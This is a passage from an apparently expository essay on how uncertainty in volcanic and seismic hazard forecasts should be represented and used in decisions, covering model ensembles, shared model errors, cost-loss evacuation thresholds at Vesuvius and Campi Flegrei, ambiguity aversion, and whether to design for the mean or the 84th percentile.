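Some earthquake specialists nevertheless hold that the mean of a logic tree is the hazard and that its percentiles have no meaning. The coin example is a good reason to report the percentiles. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva go further and say that, as a single summary, the mean is no more legitimate than the median or the most likely value. Their claim is harder to accept, given Howard's argument that only the mean is consistent as the probability for a single year.

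The two readings give the same forecast for next year, but their forecasts can diverge as evidence accumulates. The table shows the results of applying Bayes' rule to the five-model example after a run of years without an eruption.

| Quiet years observed | One of the five models is right | Matched beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| 500 | 2.0% | 0.4% |

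If one of the five models must be right, the forecast cannot fall below 2%, however long the volcano stays quiet. With the beta distribution, the data can move the forecast outside the range of the models' forecasts. This is a strong reason to prefer the ensemble reading whenever the list of models might be incomplete.

Measuring relative skill is difficult when events are rare. Suppose the volcano erupted once in the past 20 years. The chance of exactly one eruption is 38% under the 5% model, 27% under the 2% model and 6% under the 20% model. Weighting each of the five models by this probability lowers the mean forecast from 10% to 7%. If there had been two eruptions, the weighted mean would be about 11%, so a single extra eruption can undo that reduction. And if the modellers used those 20 years to build their models, weighting the models by this probability counts the same evidence twice.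 For these reasons, the weights usually rest partly on expert judgement.

### Models that share their mistakes

The spread among models reflects only the errors that differ between them. If five teams use the same catalogue and it is missing half of the older eruptions, all five probabilities will tend to be too low, even if they agree closely.

A simple formula shows how much the spread can miss. Suppose every model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance that we can expect to see among the models is then

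(1 − ρ)σ².

With a correlation ρ of 0.5, the visible spread accounts for half of the true variance. In the five-model example, doubling the variance to correct for this would widen the interval from 2%–23% to about 0.5%–29%. With a correlation of 0.9, only a tenth of the variance would be visible. Forecasters can rarely measure ρ, because they would need many past cases where they know both the models' probabilities and the true frequency. They can at least list what the models have in common and show how the interval changes for different values of ρ.

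Adding more models of the same kind helps little. The error variance of the average of N models is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]. If ρ is 0.5, going from five models to fifty reduces this variance only from 0.60σ² to 0.51σ². Adding one model built from different data would help more than adding 45 more of the same kind.

The four flood curves for the Kamp River all come from the same 71 yearly peaks. Marzocchi and Montanari fit a beta distribution to the probabilities that these curves give for a flow above 347 cubic metres per second. The spread of those probabilities reflects the choice of curve, but not how different the curves might have been if those 71 years had included one more great flood.

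Near-copies of a model cause a related problem. If one team submits three almost identical versions of its 20% model, and each counts as a full model, the mean rises from 10% to 13%. If the team with the 8% model does the same, the mean hardly moves but the variance falls by about a quarter. Splitting one model's weight among its three versions removes both effects. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva say that the weights must account for such correlation, or the distribution will be biased. But reweighting cannot correct an error that all the models share, because it doesn't add the missing information.

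### Ashfall at Campi Flegrei

A study of Campi Flegrei shows how a method that includes uncertainty can still understate it. In *Sensitivity test and ensemble hazard assessment for tephra fallout at Campi Flegrei*, Selva, Costa and colleagues (2018) simulated how wind would carry ash from small, medium and large explosive eruptions, for the full range of winds and possible vents. They then changed parts of the calculation to see which choices affected the results.

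The share of very fine ash, combined with how the fine particles clump together, had the largest effect. Switching to a different set of weather data or treating underwater vents differently had little effect. Single fine particles can drift a long way, but clumps are heavier and fall sooner. When magma meets water, much of the fine ash can form small pellets, which may add greatly to the ash load close to the volcano.

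The study produced five versions of the Bayesian event tree, each with its own second-order distribution. Marzocchi and colleagues later compared the five distributions for the probability that an eruption would drop more than 300 kg of tephra per square metre at one site inside the caldera. The distributions overlapped well at many other points in the caldera but barely overlapped at this site, so at least some of them had to be too narrow. Publishing any one of them alone would have given a narrow interval that most of the others contradicted.

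Marzocchi and colleagues combined the five distributions by keeping only the mean of each, weighting the means and fitting a beta distribution to them. The resulting distribution is wider than any of the five. Selva and colleagues note that a standard Bayesian analysis would have left out the uncertainty from these alternative versions.

The combined distribution may still be too narrow, because using only each model's mean discards the uncertainty around it. The total variance is the variance between the means plus the average variance within the models' distributions. In the five-model example, if each model's own probability had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the variance would rise from 0.00436 to 0.00526 and the interval would become about 1.4% to 24%. The change is small because the models disagree so much. If they agreed closely, most of the total variance would come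 from the uncertainty within each model.

The five versions at Campi Flegrei treat the ash differently, but they also share the same event-tree design. If the part of the calculation they have in common uses the wrong relative frequency for large eruptions, for example, all five will be wrong in the same direction.

### When the whole argument may be wrong

Forecasters can leave room in the calculation for an error that none of their models covers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

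P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A scientific report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose, hypothetically, that this probability is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of the catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

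The answer depends heavily on the third input, which is also the hardest to estimate. Only that input varies in the table.

| Chance of the event if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 10 in a million |

The formula shows that a probability of "one in a billion" shouldn't be relied on unless there is also an argument that the event would be very unlikely even if the argument for that figure were wrong. The Aso estimate, a few in a billion per century, needs a second argument of this kind. The formula can't provide a precise figure to replace the original one.

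Ord and colleagues cite some evidence about how often arguments fail. One statistical estimate is that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. But many wrong papers are never retracted. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying, and many of these would not have changed a conclusion. The rate of serious flaws therefore lies somewhere between the two figures, and it may differ a good deal from field to field.

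"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible failures into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made an error of modelling. They understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. For a volcano, an error of theory might be a wrong idea of what makes a magma reservoir fail, and an error of modelling might be an event tree without a branch for the collapse of the ground above it.

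### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. A safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an earlier machine in the United States, had put the risk from one exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the published risk.

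In 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the case for its safety. Part of that case was that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. But nobody would be alive to notice if they had, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. The episode supports the claim that experts overlook flaws in important safety arguments. It also shows that a flawed argument can have a correct conclusion, so the chance of disaster given a flaw may be very small.

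The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was that it might create a black hole. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the overall probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument that the figure was that low and called for further analysis before the machine was switched on. It has since run for years without harm, but that was likely whether the risk was one in a billion or one in ten thousand.

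They also praise the collider's safety study for backing up its first argument with others. The first argument was that any black holes would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If that was wrong too, similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. But arguments can share mistakes, just as models can. If a tenth of the first argument's possible failures come from an assumption that the second also makes, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 10,000.

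Nearly any correction for an undiscovered flaw raises an estimate close to zero, because the estimate can hardly go any lower. By the same reasoning, doubts should lower an estimate close to 100%. For a middling probability, a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could be flawed. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

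A one-in-a-thousand chance of error makes almost no difference to an ordinary eruption forecast of 10%, but a larger chance of a shared flaw does matter. Suppose the forecasters in the five-model example think there is a one-in-five chance that all their models are misleading. If the models are misleading, the forecasters would instead use a broad distribution based on similar volcanoes, with a mean of 20% and an interval of about 1% to 53%. Mixing the two distributions with weights of 80% and 20% raises the forecast from 10% to 12% and widens the interval from 2%–23% to 2%–32%. The one-in-five chance is a judgement, but leaving it out would mean assuming that the chance is zero.

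### Slightly wrong models

Even a small flaw can ruin a forecast if the errors grow. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, in *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, imagine a pond in which ρ is the number of fish as a share of the most it can hold. Their model for the following week is

ρₜ₊₁ = 4ρₜ(1 − ρₜ).

The real pond follows a slightly different equation from the model's, but over one week the model is never wrong by more than 0.005. Since nobody knows the exact number of fish at the start, the forecasters run the model from 1,024 plausible starting values and calculate probabilities from the results. Weather services use a similar method.

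If the model were perfect, this would work well. With the small flaw, the model's probabilities are close to the true ones at first, but in the main example they have separated completely by the eighth week. Under the model, the pond is then almost certainly less than half full, while under the true equation it is almost certainly more than half full. This happens because errors in this equation roughly double each week, so an error of 0.005 can grow in seven doublings to 0.64, which is most of the possible range.

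Bradley and colleagues repeated the test with 2,047 different starting distributions. In about a third of them, the model's probabilities diverged from the correct ones as badly as in the example. In another third they diverged less, and in the rest they stayed fairly close. In practice, a forecaster would not know which group their case belonged to. Running the model from more starting values wouldn't help, because every run contains the same flaw.

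It is unclear how far this carries over to volcanoes. A forecast based on counting past eruptions does not feed its output back into itself, so it has no such error to amplify. The argument applies better to simulations that follow magma or wind forward in time. In the pond, the two sets of probabilities also came together again by about week 16, when the starting point no longer mattered. The ashfall study at Campi Flegrei resembles that long-run case, since it covers the whole range of winds rather than forecasting the wind on a particular day. Bradley and colleagues warn that similar equations need not have similar long-run behaviour, and that a changing system such as the climate may never settle down.

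Using several models with different equations offers some protection against an error in any one of them. A forecaster who ran a few different equations for the pond would probably find that their predictions differed by week eight, and could report a wide interval. This works only if the equations differ in ways that affect the forecast.

### Numbers or opinions

Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, doubts that many such probabilities mean anything. In *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* (2022), he describes much policy modelling as "a mechanical amplification of the opinions and ad hoc choices" of the modellers. He uses the term "quantifauxcation" for attaching a meaningless number to something and then trusting it because it is a number.

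One of Stark's criticisms applies directly to the beta matching. A confidence interval is valid when the data are a random sample or have random errors. A collection of models meets neither condition, because it contains whatever models researchers happened to build. Stark says that calculating a mean, a standard deviation and an interval from such a collection gives numbers that only look like statistics. He also rejects inferring a probability from a past rate. A sequence that alternates strictly between heads and tails is 50% heads but is not random. He argues that seismologists have no basis in physics for treating earthquakes as cards dealt from a shuffled pack, and he points to three destructive earthquakes in places that hazard maps had shown as relatively safe.

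The earthquakes are weaker evidence than they seem. Even if the maps are accurate, some earthquakes should occur in low-hazard areas, because the maps cover the whole world. Three earthquakes are too few to show whether there were more than the maps implied. The point about sampling is much stronger. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva require the models to be an unbiased sample of what scientists do not know, but they give no procedure that would guarantee this.

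Marzocchi and colleagues answered an earlier version of Stark's essay, published in 2017. They argued that it rests on a false syllogism: science is objective, hazard analysis relies on expert judgement, and therefore hazard analysis is not science. In their view, all science involves judgement, and a forecast is scientific if observations could show it to be wrong, no matter whose opinions it is based on. Marzocchi and Montanari repeated the point in 2026 and added that the judgements must be stated openly.

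This is a good answer to the charge of subjectivity, but it also changes what the interval means. The 2% to 23% in the five-model example is a judgement about where the frequency lies, calculated by a stated rule from stated models, so forecasters should not present it as a confidence interval. Like a doctor's estimate, such a judgement can be useful without random sampling if there is some record of how well similar judgements have turned out.

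Most dangerous volcanoes have no such record, so for now critics can examine a forecast's assumptions but not its results. At Campi Flegrei, anyone who thinks one of the five versions handles ash clumping badly can lower its weight, recalculate the probability and see whether it changes enough to matter.

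## Choosing an action when the probability is uncertain

Reweighting the models matters to officials only if it could change their decision. In the simplest case, that decision depends on whether the forecast probability is above or below the cost-loss ratio.

### The cost-loss rule

The rule also works when protection prevents only part of the damage. Suppose an eruption would cause damage D to an unprotected town, and protection at a cost of C would reduce this by L. If the forecast probability is p, the expected expense is pD without protection and C + p(D − L) with it. Protection is therefore cheaper when

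C + p(D − L) < pD, or p > C/L.

The total damage D drops out because the damage that nobody can prevent is the same whether or not anyone acts. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, traces the rule to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977.

In the five-model example, the probabilities of an eruption next year were 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 20%, with a mean of 10%. If protection costs 15 million and would prevent a loss of 100 million in an eruption, the cost-loss ratio is 15%. The expected preventable loss is 10 million, so protection costs 5 million more than it saves on average, and officials should not act.

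### Evacuating Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei

The main cost of an evacuation is lost income and the main benefit is lives saved, so the rule needs a money value for each life. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, worked one out for Vesuvius from what the authorities were already willing to pay. A public scheme offered families €30,000 to leave the red zone, the area that officials would evacuate before an eruption. For an average family of 3.5 people, that is about €8,600 per person.

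They estimated a resident's chance of dying in an eruption at about 1%, based on three large eruptions in 2,000 years, 40 remaining years of life and a 15% chance of being in the path of a pyroclastic flow. Paying €8,600 to remove a 1% chance of death implies a value of €860,000 per life, and they used €800,000 as a minimum.

The cost-loss ratio for an evacuation is then

C/L = R/(V × E),

where R is the economic loss per evacuee, V is the value of a life saved and E is the share of evacuees who would owe their lives to the evacuation if the eruption happened. Woo (2008) had derived evacuation criteria in terms of this share. The number of evacuees cancels out. Three months away from home costs about €8,000 per person, so R/V is 1%. With E at 10%, officials should evacuate once the probability passes 10%, even though nine such evacuations in ten would turn out to be unnecessary.

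Marzocchi and Woo think many volcanologists would hesitate at that probability, because a false alarm damages their reputation. But a resident might find even a 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow intolerable. *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2007) had already proposed setting the rules while the volcano is quiet, so that others can examine them before a crisis.

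The threshold is also uncertain. Marzocchi and Woo think flows would reach 10% to 20% of the zone and that 10% to 20% of residents might fail to leave in time. E could then be from 8% to 18%, which gives thresholds from 12.5% down to about 5.6%. The value of a life depends on an eruption rate estimated from three eruptions. Using the Jeffreys prior for that rate and keeping E at 10% gives a threshold between about 3% and 20%. A higher eruption rate raises the threshold because the same €8,600 then buys more safety, which implies a lower value per life. Marzocchi and Woo call their figures illustrative and expect the civil protection authorities to revise many of them.

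The formula gives different thresholds for different people. Frail residents are more likely to die in an eruption, so E is higher for them, their threshold is lower, and officials should move them earlier. Visitors also have a lower threshold because they lose less by leaving. For an outer zone that only an unusually large eruption would reach, the rule may never justify an evacuation. Marzocchi and Woo estimate that an eruption of Vesuvius would have about a 10% chance of being that large. Even if an eruption were certain, the rule would justify evacuating the outer zone only if leaving would save the lives of more than 10% of its residents, which they consider unlikely.

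Nobody knows where the next vent at Campi Flegrei will open. Marzocchi and Woo divide the caldera into squares 1 km across and calculate the chance that a pyroclastic flow will reach each one. They assume that a flow would kill everyone in a square it reached, so E is 1 and the threshold is 1%. However, they compare this threshold with a monthly probability, while the cost covers a three-month evacuation. If the threat were steady, the matching monthly threshold would be about 0.33%, and the evacuated area would be larger.

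### Why one choice needs only the mean

The beta distribution fitted to the five models gives about a 20% chance that the long-run frequency is above 15%. This possibility does not change which action officials should choose if they face a single choice with fixed losses and cannot learn more first.

Let an action lead to harm A if the volcano erupts and harm B if it does not. If the long-run frequency is φ, the expected harm is

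φA + (1 − φ)B.

This is linear in φ, so averaging it over the second-order distribution gives mA + (1 − m)B, which depends on the mean m but not on the variance. The best choice is therefore the same for a volcano whose frequency is known to be 10% as for the five-model volcano. Howard uses this reasoning to conclude that a decision that cannot wait should use the mean.

The result holds even for officials whose fear of a loss grows faster than its cost. They can give a catastrophe a very high value of A, which changes the threshold but leaves the line straight.

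Choosing the action that is better under most of the models can lead to the wrong choice. At the poorly understood volcano, protection cost 10 million and prevented a loss of 100 million. On average, protecting loses 9 million if the 1% model is right and 6 million if the 4% model is right, but saves 30 million if the 40% model is right. Averaged across the three models, protection is worthwhile even though it loses money under two of them.

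### Repeated and linked exposures

The straight-line argument fails when losses are nonlinear in the probability, which Mosleh and Bier give as a case where the spread matters. Suppose a regulator will close a factory near the volcano if later research puts the frequency above 15%. The owner faces about a 20% chance of closure under the five-model distribution, but none if the frequency is already known to be 10%.

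Repetition has a similar effect. The chance of eruptions in two given years is φ² for a fixed frequency φ, and the average of φ² is the square of the mean plus the variance. For the five models, that is 0.01 + 0.00436, or about 1.44%. Multiplying 10% by 10% gives only 1%, which is too low because both years share the same unknown frequency.

Over ten years, both volcanoes have one eruption on average, but the chances of none and of several differ:

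| Outcome in ten years | Frequency known to be 10% | Five-model distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 35% | 42% |
| At least one eruption | 65% | 58% |
| Three or more eruptions | 7% | 10.5% |

At the five-model volcano, a relief fund that can pay for only two eruptions is more likely to run out, but a hotel that would close for good after the first eruption is more likely to stay open. More uncertainty about the frequency therefore doesn't always justify more caution. The same arithmetic applies to an insurer that covers ten distant volcanoes with probabilities from one model, because an error in the model would affect all ten.

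*The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities* (Myers, 1993) demonstrates the effect with a computer program that makes 100 attempts, gaining a point for each success and losing one for each failure. When the chance of success is known to be 50%, the scores cluster around zero. When it is equally likely to be 25% or 75% for the whole run, about half the runs end near −50 and half near +50. The average score is zero in both cases. But if a score below −30 meant ruin, ruin would be very rare in the first case and would happen in about half the runs in the second.

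Myers accepts that the mean is enough for a single attempt, or if only the average score matters. He also argues that someone in a strong position will tend to avoid the uncertain option, while someone already in trouble may choose it because it offers a better chance of escape. Governments rarely know they will face a decision only once, so the mean alone is enough for fewer hazard decisions than it might seem.

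### Waiting for better information

A wide distribution also matters when officials can learn more before they choose. At the five-model volcano, they would not protect on present evidence. If one of the models is right and they could find out which, they would protect only if it were the 20% model, where protecting saves 5 million on average. That model has a one in five chance of being right, so the information is worth 1 million, or 1% of the preventable loss. The fitted beta distribution gives almost the same figure, 1.1%. A study of the frequency isn't worth buying for this one decision if it costs more than this.

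Knowing whether the volcano will erupt would be worth about eight times as much as knowing the frequency. Officials would then pay for protection only when it was needed, which would reduce their expected expense from 10 million to 1.5 million. Howard proved that knowing the outcome is always worth at least as much as knowing the frequency. For this decision, monitoring that detects an approaching eruption could therefore be a better investment than another study of the long-term rate.

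Information has no value for a decision it cannot change. Suppose officials watch the five-model volcano for one more year. Under the beta distribution, the forecast rises to 14.4% if the volcano erupts and falls to 9.5% if it stays quiet. Both forecasts are below the threshold, so officials would leave the town unprotected in either case. Two eruptions in two years, however, would raise the forecast to 18.3% and justify protection.

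Two volcanoes with the same 15% forecast can differ greatly in how much it is worth to learn more about the probability. At the well-recorded volcano, where the frequency was between 13% and 17%, both above the cost-loss ratio of 10%, learning the exact frequency is worth practically nothing. At the poorly understood one, learning which of the three models is right would reduce the expected expense from 10 million to 5 million. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, a week's delay costs only about 300,000 in expected losses, so a study that could settle the question in a week would be well worth the wait.

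During a crisis, the risk is not spread evenly, and people need time to leave. Marzocchi and Woo consider officials who have already seen the probability pass the threshold but want to wait for the next scientific bulletin in case the threat subsides. Their rule is to evacuate at once if

ΔU > O × C/L,

where ΔU is the extra share of people who would fail to get out because of the delay, and O is the odds that the threat will fall rather than rise. With even odds and a cost-loss ratio of 10%, officials should go ahead if waiting would leave more than an extra 10% of residents behind. If the threat is four times as likely to rise as to fall, the figure is 2.5%. Around Naples, where blocked roads could cause gridlock, Marzocchi and Woo would usually advise against waiting.

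The rule overstates the danger of waiting because it assumes that an eruption always follows a rising threat. If an eruption followed only half the time, the limit with even odds would be 20% instead of 10%.

### The value of imperfect forecasts

No forecast is perfect, but an imperfect one may still save much of what a perfect one would. Meteorologists measure this by its relative or potential economic value:

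value = (E₀ − E)/(E₀ − Eₚ).

E is the average expense of someone who follows the forecast, and Eₚ is the expense with a perfect forecast. E₀ is the expense of the better fixed policy, either always protecting or never protecting, chosen from the long-term frequency alone. The value is 100% for a perfect forecast, 0% for one that is only as good as the fixed policy, and negative for one that is worse.

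Ardid, Dempsey and Cronin (2026), in *Integrating Transfer Learning and Socio-Economic Value Metrics to Improve Eruption Forecasting*, applied this measure to machine-learning eruption forecasts. They examined the 2014 eruption of Ontake in Japan and the 2019 eruption of Whakaari in New Zealand, both of which killed visitors, along with hypothetical eruptions with severe consequences. They found that the forecasts could have reduced avoidable losses by 30% to 90%, and that the best alert thresholds fell within a stable range across volcanoes and cost assumptions.

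In their analysis, forecasts were most valuable when they missed as few eruptions as possible, rather than when they were most statistically accurate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 2% of forecast windows contain an eruption. A strict alert threshold misses 20% of eruptions and gives false alarms in 10% of quiet windows. A sensitive threshold misses 5% of eruptions but gives false alarms in 20% of quiet windows.

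| Alert threshold | Value if C/L is 1% | Value if C/L is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 54% |
| Sensitive | 70% | 43% |

The sensitive threshold is better only when protection costs very little compared with the loss. Closing a crater to tourists for a few days probably meets that condition, but evacuating a city for three months may not. The 30% to 90% range is encouraging for places like Whakaari and Ontake, but the analysis covered past and imagined eruptions. A live trial would also have to count the cost of every alarm during years without an eruption.

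Forecasts can also become less valuable as events become more extreme. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) tested forecasts of the AE index, which measures magnetic disturbances around the polar regions. As the threshold for an event rose from 800 to 1,200 nanotesla, the basic model became less valuable and helped a narrower range of users. Similarly, a forecast that has proved useful for small eruptions may be much less useful for large ones.

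### Aversion to ambiguity

Many people prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, even for a single choice. *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018) introduces the subject with Daniel Ellsberg's example of two urns of black and white balls. Half the balls in one urn are known to be black, while the mixture in the other is unknown. People tend to prefer betting on the known urn whether they must bet on black or white. No single set of probabilities can explain both preferences, because black and white cannot both be less likely than 50% in the unknown urn.

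If this preference is reasonable, officials could treat the five-model volcano as worse than one with a frequency known to be 10%. They could use the max-min rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, to judge each action by its worst expected result across a set of probabilities. Leaving the town unprotected has an expected loss of 20 million under the 20% model, while protecting it costs 15 million under every model, so officials who follow the rule would protect the town.

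Max-min explains Ellsberg's choices, always ranks the options consistently, and can be used when nobody can justify weights for the models. But a single extreme model can determine the decision. If a sixth team gave a probability of 50%, the rule would justify spending up to 50 million, however little anyone trusted that team. In a similar example from Hill, any mixture of balls is possible in the unknown urn, and max-min rates a bet on black from that urn below the same bet on an urn known to have 1 black ball in 100.

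Defenders reply that the set should contain only the probabilities a person takes seriously. Hill points out that a smaller set could then mean either that the person knows more or that they tolerate uncertainty better. This is a problem when scientists are supposed to supply the facts for a public decision and officials the values. If scientists give a range of 2% to 20%, officials cannot tell how much it reflects the scientists' own caution.

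A less extreme version takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With a weight α on the worst case, leaving the town unprotected scores 20α + 2(1 − α), which exceeds 15 when α is above about 0.72. Another version ranks one action above another only if it does better under every model. Neither action does so in this example, so this version doesn't choose between them.

Max-min also violates the sure-thing principle, which requires that a result shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. Critics argue that people who violate this principle make bad choices when they face a series of decisions, as in a volcanic crisis. Gilboa and others think max-min's better treatment of weak evidence can outweigh this drawback. Also, not everyone is averse to ambiguity. Hill notes that if the urns had ten colours instead of two, people would tend to bet on the urn with the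 unknown mix.

The smooth-ambiguity rule keeps the weights. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed it in 2005, and it belongs to the two-stage methods surveyed by Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*. The decision-maker first calculates the expected loss under each model, then combines the results in a way that gives extra importance to the bad ones. One simple version is

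equivalent loss = (Σ wᵢxᵢᵏ)^(1/k),

where xᵢ is the expected loss under model i, wᵢ is the model's weight and k is at least 1. A higher k means more aversion to ambiguity. For the unprotected town, the results in millions are:

| k | Equivalent loss |
|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 10.0 |
| 2 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited (max-min) | 20.0 |

Protection costs 15 million whatever the value of k, so officials would act only if k were about 5 or more. Scientists can supply the weights and officials can choose k, which keeps beliefs separate from attitudes. A model with little weight also has little effect unless k is very high. But the rule needs a full set of weights, which may be missing, and there is no obvious way to choose k for a whole community.

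Both rules also depend on how forecasters divide uncertainty between chance and lack of knowledge. Liou and Abrahamson (2024), in *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, explain that forecasters who use a simplified earthquake model attribute more of the uncertainty to chance and less to lack of knowledge than those who use a detailed one. The mean hazard is the same with either model, so an official who follows the mean would make the same decision, but an ambiguity-averse official might not.

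### Mean or high percentile

A simpler way to be cautious is to replace the mean with a high percentile of the second-order distribution, usually the 84th, which is one standard deviation above the mean in a normal distribution. For the five-model volcano, the 84th percentile is about 16%. If the cost-loss ratio is 15%, a decision-maker using the mean would not act, but one using the 84th percentile would. Marzocchi and colleagues consider such a percentile a legitimate precaution when much of the distribution lies above a threshold for action, but add that real decisions should depend on the losses as well as the hazard.

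New Zealand uses the 84th percentile to set its tsunami evacuation zones. The National Emergency Management Agency's *Directors Statement of Intent New national approach for tsunami evacuation zones* (2024) bases the zone on a wave at least as large as the 2,500-year tsunami "at the 84% confidence level". Models give different estimates of the wave size that is exceeded on average once in 2,500 years, so planners choose a size that they are 84% confident is at least as large as the true value. The agency's guideline *Tsunami Evacuation* (2025) replaces the system of several zones with a single Blue Zone, and existing maps should follow it by July 2031.

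Practice varies for nuclear plants. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) gives the mean and the 84th percentile as two ways designers allow for uncertainty about earthquake shaking. The main US design standard uses the mean, with a target of 1 in 100,000 a year for unacceptable performance of the most important safety systems. British regulators, according to a tender document on Contracts Finder, ask for protection against natural hazards with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, "conservatively evaluated".

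*The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* argues that if designers need a single hazard curve, the mean is always preferable to a percentile. The mean is consistent with how modern statisticians interpret probability, and with safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. It also responds to uncertainty. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas describe two large American studies from around 1990 that gave similar medians for the same sites. One had a much wider spread between its percentiles and so gave a much higher mean, because a few very high estimates raise an average more than a few very low ones reduce it.

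But the mean depends on whether designers average the shaking or the probabilities. Suppose two equally trusted models put the shaking with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 at 0.2 and 0.6 times the acceleration of gravity, and that in both models doubling the shaking divides the probability by four. Averaging the two levels of shaking gives 0.40. Averaging the probabilities first, and then finding the shaking with a mean probability of 1 in 10,000, gives 0.45. *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008) suggests that the first method may suit current engineering practice better. The second follows from the expected-loss argument, because it averages the probabilities. Percentile curves avoid the problem, because they are the same whether designers take percentiles of the probability or of the shaking.

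In *Explicit Incorporation of Uncertainties in Determination of Safe Shutdown Earthquake*, Hashemi, Elkhoraibi and Gregor (2019) favour a percentile for a different reason. They say that under the mean-based US standard, a less accurate analysis can lead to a weaker design, so owners have little incentive to investigate a site thoroughly. They propose using the 84th percentile of the yearly probability of failure, which would keep the present design level for a well-studied site and raise it for a site with more uncertainty. In their formula, an increase of 0.1 in the combined logarithmic uncertainty raises the design shaking by about 10%.

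### Caution or double counting

The mean already includes the possibility that the frequency is high. At the five-model volcano, following the 84th percentile means spending 15 million to prevent an expected loss of 10 million. Officials would be treating the 100 million loss as if it were about 163 million. At a volcano whose frequency is 10% with a standard deviation of only one percentage point, officials following the same rule would treat it as about 110 million. Two towns with the same expected number of deaths could receive different protection because scientists know less about one of the volcanoes.

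There may be good reasons to spend the extra 5 million, but most fit better elsewhere in the calculation. If the loss of 100 million leaves out grief, lasting displacement or damage to public trust, officials can raise the figure. At 150 million, the cost-loss ratio falls to 10%, and protection breaks even at the mean probability. If the models may share a flaw, forecasters can widen the distribution, which also changes its mean. After these changes, using a high percentile as well would count the same concerns twice.

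Safety limits can already contain an allowance for uncertainty. Hashemi and colleagues say that regulators set the limits on the mean probability of failure very low because they knew how uncertain the estimates were. Comparing a high percentile of the probability, instead of the mean, with the same limit would then allow for the uncertainty twice. Their proposal avoids this by adjusting the rule so that nothing changes for a well-studied site.

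A fixed percentile is also an unreliable way to be cautious. Hashemi and colleagues put the 84th percentile of the yearly probability of failure at 2.7 to 4.5 times the median for typical sites in the central and eastern United States. If the distribution is lognormal, the 84th percentile is about 1.6 times the mean at the lower end of that range and 1.5 times at the upper end, because the mean rises faster than the percentile as the distribution widens. With enough uncertainty, the 84th percentile falls below the mean.

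How forecasters describe their uncertainty can have an even larger effect. The volcano discussed earlier had a 15% eruption frequency, which came from a 5% chance in years of low reservoir pressure and an 85% chance in other years. The mean of the second-order distribution is 15% whether it describes the long-run frequency or the chance given the unknown pressure, but the 84th percentile is about 16% in the first case and 5% in the second. It is 5% in the second case because the pressure has an 87.5% probability of being low.

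A percentile is easier to defend as a convention where nobody has estimated the losses. A tsunami that starts close to the coast may leave no time for an official warning, and adding a few streets to an evacuation map costs little compared with the lives it could save. The cost-loss ratio is so low that using the mean might well produce a similar zone. For a nuclear plant or a city evacuation, where extra caution is expensive, officials have more reason to estimate the losses and use the mean.

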